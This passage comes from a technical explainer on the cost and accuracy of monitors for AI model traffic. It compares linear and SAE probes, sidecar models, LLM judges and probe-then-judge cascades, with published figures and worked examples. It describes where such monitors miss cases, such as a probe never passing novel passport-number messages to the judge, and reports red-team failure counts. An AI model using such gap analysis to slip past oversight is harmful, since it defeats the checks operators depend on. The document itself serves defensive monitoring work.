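The 2*N* rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that this adds 262,144 × *S* operations per token for Llama 3.1 8B, where *S* is the length of the text in tokens. This increases the 2*N* figure by about 7% at 4,000 tokens and doubles it at about 61,000.

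A linear probe has one weight for each number it reads. A probe that reads *L* layers of width *d* needs 2*Ld* operations per token, or 8,192 for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 667,000 operations per token (2 × 62 layers × a width of 5,376), compared with 8 billion for a separate 4B model. The layer count and width come from the printout of the model's structure in *Gemma explained*, a Google blog post (Ji, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues, who give this example, put the probe's figure at 377,000 because they used the wrong dimensions, 46 layers with a width of 4,096.

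The figure of 8 billion operations is also slightly high. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), 675 million of the 4B model's parameters are embeddings, which the model only looks up when it reads a token. The other 3.2 billion parameters need about 6.4 billion operations. With both corrections, the probe's share of operations is still negligible, at about 1/10,000 of the 4B model's instead of 1/21,000.

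Larger probes also take little compute. The attention probes that Kramár and colleagues designed would need roughly 840,000 operations per token on Llama 3.1 8B. The computation per token doesn't grow as a reply gets longer, even though each new token changes all the attention weights, because the probe keeps two running sums for each head, Σ e^(q·yₜ)(v·yₜ) and Σ e^(q·yₜ). Each new token adds one term to each sum, and dividing the first by the second gives the updated score.

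An SAE encoder takes much more compute than any of these probes. It performs about 268 million operations per token, counting additions as well as the 134 million multiplications mentioned earlier. This is still less than 2% of the compute needed to run Llama 3.1 8B.

### The cost of checking one message

Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Llama-3.3-70B, which has a width of 8,192. Maria Keller's message has about 20 tokens, and the judge's prompt from earlier adds about 200. If the assistant writes a 100-token reply, it processes 120 tokens, which takes about 16.8 trillion operations. The last column compares each detector's operation count with that number.

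| Detector | Tokens processed | Operations | Added to the assistant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the assistant's activations | 20 | 330,000 | 0.000002% |
| Linear probe on an 8B sidecar | 20 | 320 billion | 1.9% |
| SAE probe on an 8B sidecar | 20 | 325 billion | 1.9% |
| 8B judge with stored instructions | 35 | 560 billion | 3.3% |
| 8B judge | 220 | 3.5 trillion | 21% |
| 8B judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning | 720 | 11.5 trillion | 69% |

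With a sidecar, nearly all of the cost comes from running the sidecar itself, so choosing a simpler probe saves very little.

Stopping the sidecar early saves more computation. Goodfire's probe uses activations from layer 12 of 32, so skipping the later layers would not affect it and would cut computation from 16 billion operations per token to roughly 6 billion. On long messages, Goodfire's overlapping chunks increase computation, because the sidecar processes 128 tokens for every 96 new ones.

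A judge's one-word answer adds almost no computation, because the model produces its first output token from the pass over the prompt. Each further token takes another 16 billion operations, so reasoning can take more computation than reading the message and instructions.

Most of the plain judge's compute goes to reprocessing the same instructions for every message. About 185 tokens of the prompt come before the message and never change, so the operator can store the model's intermediate results for them and reuse these each time, which is called prompt caching. The model then has to process only the 20 tokens of the message and about 15 tokens of closing question, which reduces the judge's compute from 11 times the sidecar's to less than twice.

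The gap is also smaller for longer texts. For a 2,000-token message, a full 8B sidecar needs 32 trillion operations, and an 8B judge needs about 35 trillion even without caching. An operator who has to run a separate model anyway saves little computation by probing it instead of asking it one question. Probing saves more when it allows the operator to stop at an early layer, avoid written reasoning, or check several properties at once.

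A small fine-tuned classifier can take less compute than either. OpenAI's Privacy Filter uses 50 million parameters per token, or about 100 million operations at two per parameter. That is less than half the operations of the SAE encoder alone, and the SAE probe also needs the sidecar.

### Why the published savings differ so much

| Source | Claimed saving | Are the activations free? | Judge or other model | What the ratio counts |
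|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 10 to 500 times | No | GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 | Price |
| Kramár and colleagues | Over 10,000 times | Yes | Gemini judges | Price of API calls |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 21,000 times, or 10,000 corrected | Yes | A 4B model | Operations |
| McKenzie and colleagues | About 1,000,000 times | Yes | Models of 8 to 12 billion parameters | Operations |

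McKenzie and colleagues report that their probe on Llama-3.3-70B uses 16,384 operations per token. An 8B judge needs 16 billion, about 980,000 times as many, and a 70B judge would need about 8.5 million times as many as the probe. If the operator had to run the 70B model only to supply activations, the probe would save almost no compute compared with the 70B judge.

A ratio is also a poor guide to the operator's total bill. In the example above, replacing the plain 8B judge with a sidecar reduces the added cost from 21% to 1.9%. Replacing the sidecar with a probe on the assistant's own activations cuts the added cost nearly a millionfold, but this saves only the remaining 1.9%.

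The larger overheads are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 23% overhead for Anthropic's earlier system of fine-tuned classifiers and consider it one of the obstacles to deploying that system. Kramár and colleagues note that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service. Anthropic's fortyfold saving, by contrast, is for a whole system in which a probe selects cases for a larger classifier.

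### From operations to money

Prices aren't exactly proportional to operation counts. A provider's price covers hardware, staff and profit, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. A sidecar on rented hardware also costs money while idle.

The cost of judging a message through an API is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. Suppose a small model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Checking a million messages like Keller's would then cost about $22 with one-word answers, or about $222 with 500 tokens of reasoning per message. These token prices are invented, and an operator can substitute the provider's current ones.

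Published price comparisons may leave out the cost of reasoning tokens. Kramár and colleagues treat the tokens that Gemini 2.5 Pro generates while thinking as free, and they warn that this understates the judge's real cost.

### Asking several questions about one text

An operator can detect ten properties by running ten linear probes on the same activations, which adds almost no computation. Ten judge prompts would normally require processing the text ten times, but Tillman and Mossing describe a way to avoid most of that repetition.

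If the question comes before the text, the text's activations depend on it, so the model must process the text again for each question. If the text comes first, the model can process it once, save the intermediate results, and reuse them for each question. *Q* questions then require one pass over the text instead of *Q*, plus a pass over each short question. The saving is the same for prompted probes and judges.

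Putting the text before the instructions prevents the operator from storing the instructions between messages, because they then follow text that changes. The better order depends on the length of the text. This table counts the tokens processed for ten properties, each with 200 tokens of instructions. When the instructions come first, their last 15 tokens still follow the text.

| Length of text | Instructions first, stored between messages | Text first, shared between questions |
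|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 10 × (20 + 15) = 350 | 20 + 10 × 200 = 2,020 |
| 2,000 tokens | 10 × (2,000 + 15) = 20,150 | 2,000 + 10 × 200 = 4,000 |

With these numbers, the two orders cost the same when the text is about 200 tokens long. Storing the instructions is cheaper for short customer messages, and sharing the text is cheaper for long conversations.

Tillman and Mossing's method still requires one extra pass over each conversation, because it converts the conversation to plain text before asking about it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation in its original format and asking the serving model about it at the end, so that the model could reuse the computation from its reply. On Llama-3.3-70B, a 15-token question would take about 2.1 trillion operations, compared with 3.5 trillion for an 8B judge that has no earlier computation to reuse. They didn't test this, and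 they caution that the change might affect accuracy.

### Labelling and training

The ratios above cover only the cost of running a detector. McKenzie and colleagues state that they leave out the cost of training.

Labelling is often the largest expense for a small operator. Assuming one minute per passage and $30 an hour, labelling the 2,610 passages in Tillman and Mossing's moderation set for one property would cost about $1,300. At the invented API prices above, the same money would pay for a small judge to check nearly 60 million short messages, or about 160 years of traffic for an operator that receives 1,000 messages a day.

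The calculation favours probes much more when the service is large, the texts are long, or only an expensive judge is accurate enough. Synthetic labels reduce the probe's initial cost. A judge also needs some labelled messages for testing, so the probe's extra cost is only for labels beyond those.

Fitting a linear probe takes little computation. Collecting activations from Llama-3.3-70B for 8,000 messages of 100 tokens each would take about as many operations as running the model on 6,700 exchanges like Keller's. Researchers use more computation when they search through many designs, as Kramár and colleagues did with 100 seeds per design.

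Long texts make training much more expensive, mainly because of memory. At 8 kilobytes per token, the activations from one layer for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes. The full set of long prompts didn't fit in the memory of Kramár and colleagues' accelerator chips, so they had to keep moving data in and out during training, which caused the 22-fold increase in training cost mentioned earlier. Their custom loading software made about five times better use of the chips but took extra engineering work.

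Saving activations to disk also reduces hardware costs. It let Kramár and colleagues train probes on small machines and evaluate them on ordinary processors.

Training an SAE takes far more computation than training a probe. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on activations from about 144 billion tokens. Producing that many activations with an 8B sidecar would take as much computation as running the sidecar on 7 billion messages of Keller's length, and training the SAE would add to that. An operator can avoid this computation if a suitable public SAE exists for the model. Otherwise, the operator can train one SAE and use it for many detectors.

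An SAE with thresholds can take less compute to run than its size suggests, because it can compute only the features a detector needs. Tillman and Mossing switched their SAE from TopK to a threshold after training. Their classifier needed only about 1,000 of the 512,000 features, so a deployed detector could skip more than 99% of the encoder's work. Goodfire's encoder has to compute every feature to find the highest-scoring ones, which it keeps.

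### Upkeep and access

A probe depends on the model that supplies its activations, so an operator who changes models needs to collect activations again, refit the probe, reset the threshold and repeat the tests. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, moved from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 to a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the probe had to use the new model's activations. Collecting activations and refitting the probe take little compute if the labelled texts are still available, but the testing takes people's time. An SAE probe may also need a new SAE.

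A sidecar avoids much of this work because the operator can keep it unchanged when replacing the main model. A judge behind an API needs no retraining, but its provider may update or withdraw it, so its threshold and error rates also need periodic checks.

Connecting a probe to a live service also takes engineering work. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for their work on adding probes to Gemini. A small company with one open model would need far fewer people, but would still have to change its serving software to pass activations to the probe.

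Companies that rent a closed model without access to its activations cannot get the ten-thousandfold or millionfold savings. They can choose between a judge, a sidecar and a small fine-tuned classifier.

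## Using a probe to decide which cases a judge sees

An operator can combine a probe and a judge in a cascade, running the probe on every message and calling the judge only on the messages the probe selects. If the probe uses activations that the serving model computes anyway, nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the judge calls. Sending 5% of messages to the judge then costs about a twentieth as much as sending all of them.

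### Rules for sending cases on

Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to the probe's score. Their system clears a message that scores at or below the lower threshold and flags one that scores at or above the upper threshold. Messages in between go to the judge, whose verdict replaces the probe's.

With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.78, the probe decides seven of the ten shop messages from the first section. It clears the four that score 0.22 or less and flags Maria Keller's message, the email address and the Dublin address. The judge receives the three that the probe misclassified when used alone: the order number (0.74), Tom Okafor (0.46) and the spelled-out phone number (0.31). With its threshold at 4, the judge classifies all three correctly, so the cascade makes no mistakes and needs only three judge calls.

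Anthropic's system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, has a single threshold for escalation. The probe scores each exchange, meaning a user's message together with the model's reply. If the score is above the threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores as logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

If the probe's score is +2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is +0.65. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a classifier score that weakly favours "harmless". In Google's cascade, by contrast, the probe's score has no effect on the result once the judge has produced its output.

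Without an upper threshold, this rule would send six of the ten shop messages to the judge instead of three, but the probe could never block a user by itself. The increase would be smaller on live traffic, where few messages score highly.

Averaging the probe's and judge's scores can make the ranking worse. The probe's score of 0.74 for the order number is a logit of +1.05, and the judge's margin is 0.1 below its threshold, so the weighted average is +0.53. The average for the spelled-out phone number is −0.26. The judge alone correctly ranked the phone number above the order number, but averaging reverses their order, and no final threshold can correct that.

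### Setting the thresholds

The lower threshold should be low enough that almost every positive reaches the judge, even if many harmless messages do too. A false positive in the first stage adds one judge call, but no later stage examines a positive that the first stage misses.

A probe can escalate far more exchanges than the system ends up refusing. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, but the whole system refused only 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges went through. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have blocked about one exchange in 18.

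A first stage with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, the range that McKenzie and colleagues consider reasonable, limits the saving to a factor of 2.5 to 5 when most messages are harmless. The upper threshold in a two-threshold cascade must instead produce very few false positives, because the judge never reviews the messages it flags.

Kramár and colleagues choose both thresholds from labelled texts on which they have the probe's score and the judge's verdict:

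1. Start with every text going to the judge, and sort the texts by probe score.
2. Work up from the lowest score, replacing the judge's verdict with "clear", and record how much each replacement adds to the total error.
3. Work down from the highest score in the same way, replacing the judge's verdict with "flag".
4. Keep making whichever replacements add the least error per judge call saved, until the number of calls fits the budget.

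Of the ten shop messages, the probe can clear the four lowest-scoring and flag the three highest-scoring without error, which leaves three for the judge. Clearing the fifth-lowest, which contains a spelled-out phone number, would add one error, and so would flagging the fourth-highest, which contains an order number. An operator who can pay for only two judge calls must therefore accept one mistake.

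Replacing the judge's verdict with the probe's can also reduce the error, if the judge was wrong about a text and the probe was right. Kramár and colleagues weight each error by its seriousness, as they did when setting the threshold for the probe alone. They also describe a simpler method, which uses a band extending equally far on either side of the probe's usual threshold, but the best band may not be symmetrical.

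Setting the lower threshold takes many positive examples. If the probe sends all 300 positives in a test set to the judge, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

### Why the two must make different mistakes

Under the two-threshold rule, the cascade can differ from the judge alone only on messages the judge doesn't see. It gains accuracy when the probe is right about one of these messages and the judge would have been wrong, and loses accuracy in the reverse case. If the probe and the judge made the same mistakes, the cascade would save money but be no more accurate than the judge.

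A weak first stage can make a cascade less accurate than the judge alone. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) describes a cascade that used keywords instead of a probe and called the judge only when the keyword score was between 0.4 and 0.6. On the harder of two regulatory principles, the judge alone was 74% accurate and the cascade 67%. The test was small, with an interval of 62% to 87% for the judge, so the gap may be noise. A loss of accuracy is still plausible, because cases that the keyword stage gets confidently wrong never reach the judge.

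Averaging depends on different mistakes too. Suppose two scores have random errors of the same typical size σ, with correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a typical size of

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Averaging reduces the error by only 2.5% when the correlation is 0.9, by 13% when it is 0.5, and by 29% when there is no correlation.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely their detectors' scores agreed on the attempted attacks they had used to test their probe. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe with the external classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

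Low correlation alone doesn't show that the probe and classifier make complementary mistakes, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with the classifier and would add nothing. The case is much stronger here because the probe alone was almost as good as the larger of the two classifiers. The researchers tuned the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights were nearly the best choice for the probe and classifier.

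McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern, except that their probe improved when they combined it with a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, even though that model was worse than the probe. When they combined the probe with Gemma-3-1B prompted as a judge, the combination performed much worse than the probe alone.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies probes that detect when an AI agent is about to disclose confidential information. It reports that a second check on the same input added little, and it recommends escalating to a reviewer with different information, such as a human or a check on the agent's drafted reply. Anthropic's classifier, however, did add something from the same exchange, so an operator should measure the benefit on its own texts before adopting a second stage.

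### What three combined systems saved

The savings in this table are relative to running the second stage on everything.

| System | Second stage | Share sent on | Compute or cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Prompted or fine-tuned models | 10% to 100%, depending on budget | 2 to 3 times |
| Kramár and colleagues | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% or 8% at the lowest error | About 50 times |
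| Cunningham and colleagues | Fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | About 14 times (estimated below) |

McKenzie and colleagues sent the judge the cases whose probe scores were nearest the median, then averaged the probe's and judge's scores. They used the median to approximate the point of greatest uncertainty because their probes were poorly calibrated and an operator can compute it from recent scores without labels. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as sending it everything. With prompted Llama-3.3-70B, their strongest judge, the cascade used less compute and came close to the judge's best performance but didn't exceed it.

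This selection rule suits a test set in which half the cases are positive. If only one message in a thousand is positive, the median message is an ordinary harmless one, and the rule would mostly send the judge messages like it. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend the rule for deployment, where they would expect a probe's flags to trigger further processing.

Google's cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that the cascade is as accurate as Flash is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Beyond the best point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error, which suggests that Flash makes some mistakes that the probe doesn't. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

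The share of cases sent to Flash is unclear. Kramár and colleagues put it at 8% in one place and about 3% in another for what appears to be the same setting. A fiftieth of Flash's cost would mean about 2% if every call cost the same. That figure may be lower because the cascade can match Flash with fewer calls than it needs to reach its lowest error. These results come from test sets, and the paper doesn't report running the cascade live.

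Anthropic measured its system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The next table shows compute relative to that of an older pair of classifiers, which is set at 100.

| Anthropic's system | Relative compute overhead | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
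| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cascade accounts for only part of the 43-fold reduction from 150 to 3.5. Anthropic built the single classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and the new second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5. The updated classifier and improvements to the software that runs it gave about a threefold reduction before any cascade. That would bring 150 down to about 50, leaving a roughly 14-fold reduction for the cascade. As a rough check, 5.5% of 50 is 2.75, not far from the reported 3.5.

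Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0. The cascade saved compute but refused slightly more traffic than the single classifier did. Human testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts against the cascade, compared with two in 226,000 against the single classifier. These counts are too small to show which is safer.

Because Anthropic fine-tuned its second stage, its results don't show how well a prompted judge would work there. Google's cascade is the closer precedent for an operator who wants to prompt the second stage.

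A cascade can also work without a probe, though a first stage that costs more than a probe reduces the saving. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheaper judge called JEV passed 23% of items to GPT-6 when its confidence was too low. The cascade was 90.2% accurate, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, and its fee was 33% of GPT-6's. An operator who can't access activations could build this kind of cascade.

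Laboratories have published less about newer deployments. In July 2026, Anthropic described the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against cyber misuse, but didn't disclose whether they include a probe or a cascade. It had set them to block more borderline requests than its earlier models' classifiers did, accepting more false positives. These false positives do more harm than those in a cascade's first stage, because they block a user's request.

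### The judge's bill for a million messages

Suppose the shop's service receives a million messages like Maria Keller's, and its probe sends 5.5% of them to a judge. At the invented API prices from the previous section, the judge would cost:

| | Judge calls | One-word verdicts | 500 tokens of reasoning each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on every message | 1,000,000 | $22 | $222 |
| Judge on 5.5% | 55,000 | $1.21 | $12.21 |

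The cascade with a reasoning judge costs little more than half as much as running a plain judge on every message, so an operator can spend some of the saving on a better judge.

Suppose 1,000 of the messages contain a name, address, phone number or email address. The probe sends 95% of these to the judge, which correctly flags 90% of those it receives. If the probe's and the judge's mistakes are independent and the judge's verdict is final, the cascade catches 855, while the judge alone would catch 900.

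The shop then decides that passport numbers also count as personal data and adds them to the judge's prompt. Another 100 messages contain a passport number and no other personal data. The judge would detect 80 of these if it saw them all, but the probe sends it only 5 because the probe's training examples included no passport numbers.

| | Judge on every message | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages with familiar details | 900 caught | 855 caught |
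| 100 messages with only a passport number | 80 caught | 4 caught |

A judge is normally easy to update with a new instruction, but in the cascade that instruction affects only the messages that the probe sends on. The shop would not notice the problem from its usual figures, because the share of escalated messages hardly changes and the cascade scores as well as before on the old test set.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured a similar weakness in a probe that selects cases for human review. The probe predicted which of a model's answers to financial questions were wrong. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, reviewing the probe's top-ranked cases caught 45% of the errors, compared with 38% for the best method based on the model's output. More than half of the errors never reached a reviewer. When the researchers applied the probe to a different set of financial questions, its AUROC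 fell by 0.07 to 0.16 and its advantage disappeared.

The shop could check for missed cases by sending the judge a random 1% of the messages that the probe clears. That adds 9,450 calls and raises the judge's bill by 17%, but the sample would contain only about one of the 95 missed passport numbers. Random checks are slow to find a rare new kind of case, and the judge's false alarms may outnumber the real cases it finds.

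When the shop knows what has changed, it can test the probe directly. It could write a few dozen messages with passport numbers and count how many reach the judge. Until it retrains the probe, it could use a text pattern to send anything resembling a passport number straight to the judge.
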